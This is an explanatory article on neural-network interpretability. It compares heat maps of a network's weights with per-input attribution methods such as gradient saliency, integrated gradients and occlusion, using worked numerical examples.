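# Do heat maps of a neural network's weights explain its decisions? Weight maps compared with input attributions

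## What a weight map, a gradient and an attribution each show

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by repeated multiplication and addition, with a simple nonlinear step between rounds. The multipliers are its weights. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a large set of labelled examples, so whatever the network has learned is stored in its weights and a few added constants. A weight map shows the sign and size of each weight as a colour, placed at the position of the matching part of the input. People often read the map as the reason for a decision, saying for example that the network called an image a 3 because of the map's red regions.

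An attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a score for its contribution to one particular output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display as a heat map, with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that suppress it. These heat maps look much like weight maps but, unlike weight maps, are computed for a given input. The two can disagree even in a model simple enough to work out by hand.

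### The parts of a network

*But what is a Neural Network?*, an introduction from the animated mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, describes a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 × 28 pixels. The network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, each a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so the example classifier in the 2025 lecture slides for Stanford's course CS231n takes in 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. It returns ten class scores.

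Each unit of the network, or neuron, multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A brighter pixel raises z if its weight is positive and lowers z if its weight is negative. The bias moves the threshold, so a positive bias makes the unit activate more easily and a negative one means that it needs a larger input (University of Oxford, *Neural Networks* slides, 2025). A nonlinear function then converts z into the unit's activation, the number it passes to the next layer. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(z, 0), leaving positive sums unchanged and setting negative sums to zero. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

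The final layer produces one number per class, the class score or logit, and the highest score wins. The softmax function usually converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Most explanation methods work on the score rather than the probability. One reason, given by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, is that a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, so the probability mixes evidence about several classes. Another, given by Grabska-Barwińska (2020) in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, is that the derivatives of a probability shrink towards zero when the classifier is nearly certain.

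The derivative of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel alone changes. Formally, it is the limit of (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h as the change h shrinks to zero. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per pixel, and can also be shown as an image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a saliency or sensitivity map as showing the effect of infinitesimal changes to each pixel independently.

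### Two questions about a trained network

What a network has learned in general is a separate question from why it produced a particular output for a particular input. Researchers describe this distinction in different terms. *Feature Visualization* (2017) separates the study of what a network detects from the study of which part of an example is responsible for the network's response. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) use "interpretation" for turning an abstract concept, such as a class, into something a person can look at, and "explanation" for the collection of features that contributed to a decision on a given example.

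A weight map can only bear on the general question. Training has finished, the weights are fixed, and the map is the same for an image of a 3, an image of a 6 and a blank square. (It may not answer the general question very legibly either. When 3Blue1Brown drew the first-layer weights of a digit network as pixel patterns, they looked "almost random", with none of the neat little edges that the lesson had led viewers to expect.)

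A picture of a model's coefficients can't explain why one applicant scored higher than another, because the coefficients are the same for both. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (Rousseeuw, 2024) fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, to 1,000 German loan applications. The first applicant, a woman in her sixties, wants a small, short loan to buy a television, and the formula puts her chance of success above 90%. The second, a young man, wants a larger loan for longer, and gets 48%. Explaining the difference also requires the applicants' details. For the woman, every term of the formula was above average except the one for her high interest rate.

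### The linear case

The simplest classifier has no hidden layers and no nonlinear step. Its score for a class is

f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ

with one weight per pixel. Now raise pixel i by a small amount h and leave the rest alone. The score rises by wᵢh, so the change per unit of h is wᵢ. In symbols, ∂f/∂xᵢ = wᵢ. The image x has dropped out of the answer. For a linear classifier, then, the weight map and the signed gradient map are one and the same picture, and that picture does not change from image to image. Gradient saliency, which often shows the absolute value of the derivative, loses the distinction between red and blue but draws on the same numbers.

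The score of a particular image is a sum of different quantities, the products wᵢxᵢ. These are the contributions of the pixels, and they make a second picture. Grabska-Barwińska drew both for a linear classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with all biases set to zero. The gradients gave ten fixed images, one per digit class. The products gave a new set for every input. For an image of a 3, nearly all the pixels of the digit came out red in the map for the class "3". For an image of a 6, most pixels counted against the class "1". In each map the products added up exactly to the class score. (With a bias in the formula they would add up to the score minus the bias, which belongs to no pixel.)

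If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the contribution map is the weight map multiplied by the image's brightness at each pixel. The weights appear at full strength where the image is white, faintly where it is grey, and not at all where it is black. The weight map may have a deep red patch in the upper left corner, but if the image is black there, the patch added nothing to the image's score.

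Simonyan and colleagues start from the same linear formula but conclude that the magnitude of the weights "defines the importance of the corresponding pixels" for the class. This is true if importance means how much the score would change when a pixel changes, which is how they go on to interpret the derivative in deep networks, but not if it means how much a pixel contributed to the score of a particular image.

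The attribution algorithms give the same result for a linear model. Occlusion replaces part of the input and measures how the output changes. Setting xᵢ to zero removes the i-th term from the sum, so the change is again wᵢxᵢ. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient × input, occlusion of single features, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the score back through the layers) and two other methods are all equivalent when the model is linear and an absent feature counts as zero. The methods can differ for nonlinear networks, where the gradient also varies with the input.

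### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the gap between weights and contributions with money. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

Suppose the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The model predicts $115,000.

| | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, and also derivative | 1.05 | 10 |
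| Amount invested | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Contribution to C | $105,000 | $10,000 |

(The paper prints the last figure as $1,000. That is a slip: 10 × 1,000 is 10,000, and only that figure gives the total of $115,000 that the paper also states.)

The second investment has nearly ten times the weight of the first, but the first contributed more than ten times as much to the total. Both rankings are correct. Someone deciding where to put a spare dollar should use the weights and choose the second investment, while the products show that most of the $115,000 came from the first.

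The investor's question about the spare dollar is about sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Contribution is how much of the present output the feature accounts for. These two quantities have no settled names in the literature. Ancona and colleagues call them local and global attribution, but many other writers use "local" for an explanation of one prediction and "global" for an account of the whole model. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call them sensitivity and saliency, though "saliency map" usually means a picture of the gradient, which measures sensitivity. They make the same point about language models that the investor example makes about money. A model can be sensitive to the word at some position, but whether that word mattered to the prediction depends on which word it was. Montavon and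 colleagues use the example of a network that detects cars. The gradient shows "what makes this image more/less a car", but not the more basic matter of what makes it a car.

Sensitivities and contributions can be almost uncorrelated in practice. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared them on a small, accurate network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. They computed both quantities for each pairing of the three inputs with the three outputs, at 500 points. Correlations between the sensitivity group and the group based on gradient × input ran from −0.08 to 0.02. When the researchers ignored signs and compared only sizes, the correlation reached 0.35 at most. Part of this difference probably comes from the set-up. The inputs take negative as well as positive values, so multiplying by the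 input often flips the sign of the gradient, which cannot happen with pixels that run from 0 to 1. Even so, using one quantity in place of the other would have been badly misleading for this network.

A contribution depends on a baseline, the value that stands for an absent feature, and somebody has to choose it. The figure of $105,000 uses a baseline of zero because it compares the actual investment with no investment at all. Suppose instead that the typical client puts $99,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second. Measured against that client, the first investment contributes 1.05 × $1,000 = $1,050 and the second still contributes $10,000, so the ranking reverses again. Rousseeuw makes a choice of this kind when he measures each term of a formula from its average. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method relies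 on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a heat map should also publish its baseline. A weight map needs no baseline, but only because it doesn't compare the input with any other.

Weights depend on an arbitrary choice as well, namely the units. Rousseeuw gives a formula that predicts a car's horsepower:

horsepower = 2.466 × top speed − 13.13 × length + 0.063 × displacement − 206.9

with speed in miles per hour, length in metres and engine displacement in cubic centimetres. Length has by far the largest coefficient and displacement the smallest. Rewrite displacement in litres, and its coefficient jumps to 63, the largest of all, while every prediction stays as it was. The product does not move: a two-litre engine accounts for 126 horsepower in either version. Pixels at least share a unit, so this trap matters less for raw images than for tables of mixed measurements.

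### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether a heat map explains a decision depends on its faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous. The paper's example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it.

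People cannot detect this failure by looking. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Showing that users do better work with the explanation does not rule out the failure either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps, and their performance would improve, although no map had anything to do with how the model decided. Ancona and colleagues have a similar worry about pictures, that people favour methods whose maps match their expectations over methods that may follow the network more closely.

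Weight maps can easily be mistaken for faithful explanations because the weights are part of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against this inference. They argue that calling a method inherently interpretable is a claim that still needs testing, and they cite attention, a component of language models that supplies one number per word. Many researchers took those numbers as explanations until experiments cast doubt on them.

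Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model will probably never be found, because any simplification loses information. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still takes this graded view. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task or model to the next.

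Jacovi and Goldberg observe that using heat maps as explanations assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. This is doubtful in most networks but true in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum. Removing the first investment lowers the forecast by $105,000, while removing the second lowers it by $10,000. An explanation that credited the forecast mainly to the second investment, because of its weight of 10, would describe the formula correctly but this forecast wrongly.

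## How heat maps of weights are made

Anyone who makes a weight map has to decide which weights to draw, where to place them and how to colour them. When the weights connect directly to pixels, each weight can be placed at its pixel's position. Weights deeper in the network don't connect directly to pixels, so they have to be laid out another way, or several layers of weights have to be combined into one.

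### One image per class

The simplest case is a classifier with no hidden layer, such as the handwritten-digit network in ml4a's *looking inside neural nets*, an online guide to machine learning. Each of its ten outputs has 784 weights, one per pixel, which the program stores as a single row. Splitting each row into 28 pieces of 28 weights, stacking the pieces and colouring the weights by value gives ten pictures, one per class, each the same size as the input.

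Physicists have used this construction to find out what distinguishes two kinds of event. *Image features of a splashing drop on a solid surface* (2022) describes a network that learned to tell splashing drops from non-splashing ones. The three distinct areas of its weight map matched the small droplets that a splash throws off, the outline of the drop's main body, and the thin sheet of liquid that spreads from a drop that does not splash. To see how the network classified individual drops, the researchers also drew maps that combined the weights with the image. A follow-up, *Correlation between morphological evolution of splashing drop and exerted impact force* (2023), applies the same formula, q = Ws + b, to image sequences, so every pixel of every frame has a weight.

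### One image per hidden unit

In a fully connected network with a hidden layer, the pixels connect to hidden units instead of classes, so the first-layer weights give one picture per hidden unit. The almost random patterns that 3Blue1Brown found in a digit network were pictures of this kind. Igarashi, Yee and colleagues (2023) give a more legible example in *The effects of cavitation position on the velocity of a laser-induced microjet*. They studied how the positions of small bubbles in a liquid affect the speed of the jet that a laser pulse drives out of a narrow tube. Their network sorts photographs of 391 × 111 pixels into "Fast" and "Slow". It has 43,401 inputs (one per pixel), five hidden units and two outputs, and it classified 99.2% of test images correctly, averaged over five training runs.

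Each hidden unit's 43,401 weights became a map with red for positive, green for zero and blue for negative. Three of the five maps were almost entirely zero. The other two showed shapes like the bubbles in the photographs, but one had red where the other had blue, because the two units have output weights of opposite sign. A red patch means only that a bright pixel there raises the hidden unit's activation. Whether the hidden unit then raises or lowers the score for "Fast" depends on its output weight, which the map does not show.

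Igarashi and colleagues work through the signs for the clearer of the two maps. This unit has a positive weight to "Slow", so a bright pixel in a red area pushes the network towards "Slow". But bubbles are dark in these photographs, with values near zero, so a bubble in a red area removes a positive term from the sum and pushes the network towards "Fast". The red areas therefore mark places where bubbles are associated with fast jets, the reverse of what a reader would guess from the unit's positive weight to "Slow".

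The map also mixed two properties of the bubbles, because a weight could be large where bubbles were frequent or where they were big. The researchers had to return to the photographs to separate them. In one region near the laser's focus they counted 3 bubbles among the slowest quarter of jets and 227 among the fastest. In another red region the count rose only from 177 to 285, but the bubbles in fast jets were larger. (The published maps come from the training run that gave the clearest features. It also had the lowest test score of the five, though by a single image, and the researchers report similar maps from the others.)

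### The filters of a convolutional network

Convolutional networks, a common design for photographs, slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. They apply the same weights at every position instead of giving each pixel its own. A heat map of a filter therefore shows what pattern the filter responds to, but not where in the image that pattern should be.

The best-known pictures of weights show the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, explain why these pictures are readable. The layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 positions, which is large enough for a pattern to be visible. Each filter also has three channels, which match the red, green and blue of the input, so its 363 weights can be shown as a small colour image. A reddish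 patch in this image means that the filter responds more strongly to red light there, not that the weights are positive. Screens cannot display negative brightness, so the software shifts and rescales the weights, and zero usually appears as middle grey.

In the hidden layers, the channels no longer represent red, green and blue, and nonlinear steps come between the weights and the image's pixels. According to Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, this is why AlexNet's developers showed only the first layer's weights.

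### Hidden layers in three colours

A hidden layer can have hundreds of channels, each holding the output of one filter at every position. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reduces them to three with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). For a neuron with a 5 × 5 filter, the weights form a table with 25 rows, one per position, and a column for every input channel. NMF finds three mixtures of channels that together reproduce most of the table. The amounts of the three mixtures at each position set its red, green and blue values. Standard NMF cannot handle negative numbers, and weights are often negative, so the article uses a variant it calls one-sided NMF. Red in the resulting picture means a large amount of the first mixture, and does not show whether the weights are positive or negative.

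A simpler option is to draw the weight matrix itself, with a row for each unit at one end of the connections and a column for each unit at the other. *NNVA* (Hazarika, Li and colleagues, 2019) does this for a network that predicts protein concentrations around the membrane of a yeast cell from 35 parameters. The network's first matrix has 35 rows and 1,024 columns. The order of hidden units in a layer is arbitrary, so neighbouring columns may have nothing in common. Users can click to sort the weights within each row, which shows how strongly each parameter connects overall but no longer shows which unit each weight belongs to. The last matrix is easier to read without sorting, because its 400 columns correspond to 400 points around the membrane.

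### Maps that reach from output to input

None of these maps connects a pixel to a class in a network with hidden layers. To do that, the maker has to combine the layers. Take one hidden layer and drop the biases and the nonlinear step. The hidden values are h = W₁x and the class scores are y = W₂h, so

y = (W₂W₁)x

The product W₂W₁ has one row per class and one column per pixel, and each row folds into an image just as a linear classifier's weights do. For input i and a single output, the entry is

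CWᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. Every term is one path through the network, and the entry adds up all the paths.

The ecologists Olden and Jackson proposed using this sum to measure each variable's importance in 2002, a method known as the connection weight approach. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, point out that with linear units the sums equal the coefficients of the equivalent regression. In a nonlinear network, they are an approximation.

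Garson had published an older formula in 1991. One common version, which appears in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, first works out a score for each input:

Gᵢ = Σⱼ ( |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ| ) · |vⱼ|

and then divides it by the total for all inputs:

Iᵢ = Gᵢ / Σₖ Gₖ

The fraction in brackets is input i's share of the total weight coming into hidden unit j. Multiplying by |vⱼ| makes hidden units with strong connections to the output count more, and the final division makes the scores add up to 100%. Because the formula uses the absolute value of every weight, the scores don't show whether an input raises or lowers the output, according to the RDocumentation page on the method.

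Here is a small example with two inputs, A and B, and two hidden units whose output weights are 1 and −1.

| Input | Weight to unit 1 | Weight to unit 2 | Olden and Jackson | Garson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 75% |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 25% |

Garson's formula ranks A first, while the connection weights method gives it zero importance. Zero is correct if the hidden units are linear, because A's two paths cancel. If they are ReLU units, one path can be active without the other. For example, with B held at 1 and no biases, raising A from 0 to 1 raises the output from 1 to 2.

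Papers also give different versions of Garson's formula. Mendez and colleagues and *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021) both write the fraction as |wᵢⱼvⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼvⱼ|, with no further factor. The output weight vⱼ is then in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so a hidden unit with almost no effect on the output counts as much as any other. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* treats this omission as a defect of the original algorithm and calls the version that keeps the output weights a modification. In that paper's enzyme data, the modified formula and the connection weights method ranked the variables identically. On simulated data, *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* found that the connection weights method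 performed best of the methods tested and Garson's algorithm performed worst.

Both ideas extend to deeper networks. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) multiplies the absolute values of successive weight matrices. It proves that the result for a hidden unit is an upper limit on the size of the output's gradient with respect to that unit, so the gradient for a particular input may be much smaller. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, Koenen and Wright (2023) provide the signed version, with an option to multiply it by an input's values. They also warn that general scores for each variable usually suit images badly, because a pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours, which vary from image to image.

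The same multiplication can start from a hidden unit and run forwards. Young, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Causal Structures with a Redundant Input Neural Network*, simulated 16 gene alterations that affect the activity of 16 genes through hidden steps. They multiplied all the weight matrices from a given layer to the output and arranged each row of 16 numbers in the product as a 4 × 4 heat map. Each map shows which outputs a unit affects. They had designed the simulation so that correct maps would form recognisable shapes, such as a plus sign, and one ordinary network reproduced six of the seven shapes expected of its hidden units. This relied on L1 regularisation, a training penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. They report that without it, most of the hidden units' maps would have looked like static noise.

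Voss and colleagues call such products between any two layers expanded weights. They replace each nonlinear step with the closest linear one and take a gradient, so they don't need to know how the model stores its weights. Because the modified network is linear, this gradient is the same for every input. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they examined a neuron that detects black-and-white centres. Its direct inputs were mostly neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights from one layer further back showed that together these inputs detect an absence of colour in the centre. Expanded weights can hide a connection when two strong effects of opposite sign cancel. *Bilinear Decomposition* describes bilinear layers, whose weights can be traced from output to input without ignoring a nonlinear step.

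### Colour and scale

The same weights can look very different depending on the colour scale. Weight maps normally need a diverging scale, with two contrasting colours that fade to a neutral shade at zero. Suppose the weights run from −0.1 to 0.5 and the software stretches its colours from the lowest value to the highest. The neutral shade then falls at 0.2, and a weight of zero looks bluish, like a weight that counts against the class. The scale that Igarashi and colleagues chose shows zero in a strong colour, green, so readers have to remember that the large green areas represent weights near zero.

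A heat map's appearance depends on the range of weights its colours cover as much as on the colours themselves. If every unit has its own scale, a unit whose weights never exceed 0.02 looks as vivid as one whose weights reach 2. A single scale for the layer preserves the hundredfold difference but leaves the weaker unit's map almost blank. *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (2020) shows weights as shades from dark (negative) to white (positive). The weights lie between −1 and 1 for a car-racing task but have no bounds for a simulated four-legged robot, so the same shade may represent different values in the two tasks.

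Even on a common scale, stronger colour does not always mean more influence. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output the same but makes the unit's first-layer map ten times as strong. The connection weights, which multiply the weights along each path, stay the same because the two factors cancel. Garson's formula with the output weights gives a different result, because it turns the incoming weights into shares before multiplying by the outgoing one.

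Clipping, which gives every weight beyond some limit the same full colour, is often necessary. If one weight is 5 and all the others are below 0.1, an unclipped scale shows the others at less than 2% of full strength, too faint to see. A limit of 0.1 makes them visible, but the weight of 5 then looks almost the same as a weight just under 0.1, though it is more than fifty times as large.

Taking absolute values merges red and blue into one colour, as in many gradient saliency maps. To score their maps automatically, Young and colleagues took absolute values and then turned each pixel on or off, depending on whether it passed a threshold. They picked the threshold that best matched the known answer across their ten best models. With real data, there is no known answer to tune against, and a different threshold can make a shape appear or vanish.

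### The case for looking at weights

Voss and colleagues compare a neural network's weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program whose readable source code is missing. In their view, anyone who wants to know how the network produces its behaviour must eventually understand the weights. They also compare this work with neuroscience, where researchers work hard to map which neurons connect to which. Such a map would show only which weights are not zero. Learning whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly, would be a large further step for neuroscientists, but people who study artificial networks already have this information. Voss and colleagues find it surprising that these researchers so seldom look at weights beyond the first layer.

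This is a good argument that the answer is somewhere in the weights, but it doesn't yet show that people can find it there by looking. According to the article, the obstacles are missing context, indirect connections and scale.

A weight between two hidden neurons is hard to interpret without knowing what both neurons detect. Voss and colleagues therefore label each neuron with a feature visualisation, an image generated to activate that neuron strongly. They compare these labels to the variable names a programmer assigns when reverse-engineering a compiled program. They can also generate an image for each position in a neuron's filter and arrange the images in a grid. For one car-detecting neuron, the grid showed windows above wheels. The grid works less well for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things at the same position. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object that the generated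 images may also be hard to interpret, in which case they would not make the weights easier to understand.

Indirect connections are a problem because neurons that matter to each other may be several layers apart. InceptionV1 also has bottleneck layers, which compress many channels into a few, so their neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Expanded weights let a researcher skip a bottleneck layer and look at the wider layer before it.

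The remaining obstacle is the number of weights. Voss and colleagues usually look only at the largest, and they admit that they don't know how much the many small ones matter. Factorisation can help. Six neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture turned out to combine mainly two components, one for each kind of texture. But a component can mix opposite things, and components don't correspond to the units to which the network applies its nonlinear step. Voss and colleagues also hoped that networks with few connections would be easier to read, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, have since trained language models with most weights fixed at zero. According to a preliminary 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of language models, when a network packs more features into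 a layer than it has neurons, the weights between features overlap as well, and some of the apparent connections are interference.

Voss and colleagues concede that the three-colour pictures reveal little about what a neuron does in the larger model. But they say the pictures show whether training has produced spatial structure, which is a quick way to check that the neurons are learning. Researchers can also scan many neurons at once, which makes it easy to spot weight banding, in which the weights of a network's last convolutional layers form horizontal stripes. *Weight Banding*, a companion article, traces the stripes to global average pooling, a final step that averages each channel over the whole image and so discards position. The stripes seem to help the network preserve information about large-scale layout that the averaging would otherwise remove.

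## How gradient saliency, occlusion and relevance propagation are computed

Every attribution method begins by running the network on a particular input. The methods differ in what they compute next, and a network with two pixels and two hidden units is small enough to follow each of them by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

f = h₁ + h₂

At most one hidden unit is on at a time, so f is the difference in brightness between the two pixels, whichever is brighter. For the input (3, 1), on an arbitrary brightness scale, h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 and f = 2. (The expanded weights are zero for both pixels, because each pixel's two paths to the output cancel.)

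### Gradient saliency

A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but for very small changes to an image it behaves almost like one. Simonyan and colleagues use this to extend the linear case to deep networks. Near a given image, the score is approximately w·x + b, where w is the gradient at that image. They then display the sizes of the numbers in w, as they would for a linear classifier. The computation uses backpropagation, the same algorithm that calculates gradients during training:

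1. Run the network on the image and record each ReLU unit's gate, which is on if the unit's sum is positive and off otherwise.
2. Start with the value 1 at the class score and work backwards. Each connection multiplies the value by its weight, and each unit adds up the values that reach it from the layer above.
3. At each ReLU, keep the value if the gate is on and replace it with zero if the gate is off.
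4. The values that reach the pixels are the derivatives. Take their absolute values and, for a colour image, keep the largest of each pixel's three.

In the example, the output passes the value 1 to both hidden units. The gate of h₂ is off, so the value there becomes zero. The gate of h₁ is on, so it passes 1 × 1 to the first pixel and 1 × (−1) to the second. The gradient is (1, −1), and the saliency map, which drops the signs, is (1, 1).

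Computing a gradient saliency map takes one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels there are. Simonyan and colleagues averaged ten maps for each photograph, from ten cropped and mirrored versions. They also used the maps to find objects, but a map might cover only an object's most distinctive part, so they took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30% as samples of the background. They then used a colour-segmentation program to fill in the rest, so the neat outlines in their paper come partly from that program.

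Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the score is to each input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, object that the derivative at a point has no direct relationship to the score there. In the example network, for instance, the score at (1.01, 1) is only 0.01, but the gradient is (1, −1), the same as at (3, 1). At (0.99, 1) the score is again 0.01, but both signs of the gradient are reversed because h₁ has switched off and h₂ has switched on.

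Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a pixel's three signed derivatives give a direction in colour, such as redder or less blue, in which the score would rise. So keeping the signs doesn't show whether the pixel's present colour counts for or against the class.

### Gradient × input and integrated gradients

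Gradient × input turns the derivative into an estimate of contribution by multiplying it by the pixel's value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

At (3, 1) this gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × (−1) = −1. The two scores add up to the network's output, 2. This always happens in a ReLU network without biases, because scaling all the inputs up or down scales the output by the same factor. With biases, part of the output is not assigned to any pixel. Once the gradient is computed, the method needs only one more multiplication per pixel. According to Ancona and colleagues, the method began as a way to make attribution maps sharper, and it is unclear how much of that sharpness comes from multiplying the gradient by the image.

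The formula assumes that the slope at the input holds all the way down to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how badly this can go wrong with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so gradient × input gives x a score of zero, even though x is the only feature and raised the output from 0 to 1.

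Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input network, the derivative is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average derivative is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output.

In practice, a program blends the baseline into the input in small equal steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by x − x′. The exact attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness, so a large gap between the computed sum and this difference means that more steps are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value. A highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000.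 Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so the method takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as a single gradient.

In the two-pixel network, the first pixel is brighter than the second all along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the gradient is (1, −1) at every step. The result is (3, −1), the same as gradient × input.

The choice of baseline can change this result completely. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image for object recognition. (A near-zero score is not enough by itself, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph can also bring a class's score to zero.) But in the two-pixel network every uniform image has a score of exactly zero:

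| Baseline | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 2 |

Each row adds up to 2, so completeness can't be used to choose between them. The second pixel lowers the output, has no effect or raises it, depending on which shade of grey represents absence. A pixel equal to the baseline always gets zero attribution, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. With a black baseline, the dark bubbles in the microjet photographs would receive almost no attribution, even though the network had learned to detect them.

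The attributions also depend on the path. If the path from (0, 0) first raises the second pixel to 1 and then raises the first pixel to 3, the attributions become (1, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it gives equal scores to features that play the same role in the network and have the same values. They also claimed that only their method, or only the wider family of path methods, meets certain sets of conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others later found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and they give four corrected sets of conditions. Researchers are still studying other paths, which keep completeness and the other original conditions, except possibly the equal treatment of equivalent features (*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain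 Deep Networks*, 2025).

### Occlusion

Occlusion measures a change in output directly instead of estimating it from gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether an image classifier was recognising the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, recorded the network's probability for the correct class, and repeated this until the square had covered every part of the image. The map shows the probability recorded at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. If the dog's ball was still visible, the network's most likely label became "tennis ball".

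For a single feature, the score is

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by the baseline)

This measures contribution and requires no access to the network's weights or gradients, but it needs one forward pass for every position. An image of 224 × 224 pixels takes 64 passes with non-overlapping squares of 28 × 28 pixels, and 50,176 with single pixels. Ancona and colleagues note that methods of this type can take hours for a single image.

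In the two-pixel network, setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output by 1, to f(0, 1) = 1. Setting the second to zero raises it by 1, to f(3, 0) = 3. The occlusion scores are therefore (1, −1). They match the gradient here only by coincidence. At (5, 1) the gradient is still (1, −1), but the occlusion scores are (3, −1).

Occlusion gives the first pixel a score of 1, while gradient × input gives it 3, because only occlusion accounts for the change in which hidden units are active. As the pixel darkens from 3 to 1, the output falls from 2 to 0, in line with the original slope. Below 1, h₁ is off and h₂ turns on, so the output rises again and reaches 1 when the pixel is black. Gradient × input extends the original slope all the way to black, which would lower the output by 3 to −1, a value this network can't produce. Integrated gradients from zero also gives 3, but because it darkens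 both pixels together, so the first stays brighter and h₂ never turns on.

The size of the patch matters because features interact. Removing both pixels at once lowers the output by 2, from 2 to 0, while their separate scores of 1 and −1 add up to zero. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and only the larger squares gave maps that focused on the main subject. This is likely because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so the network can do without any one of them. Large squares avoid this problem but can't show which part of the covered area mattered.

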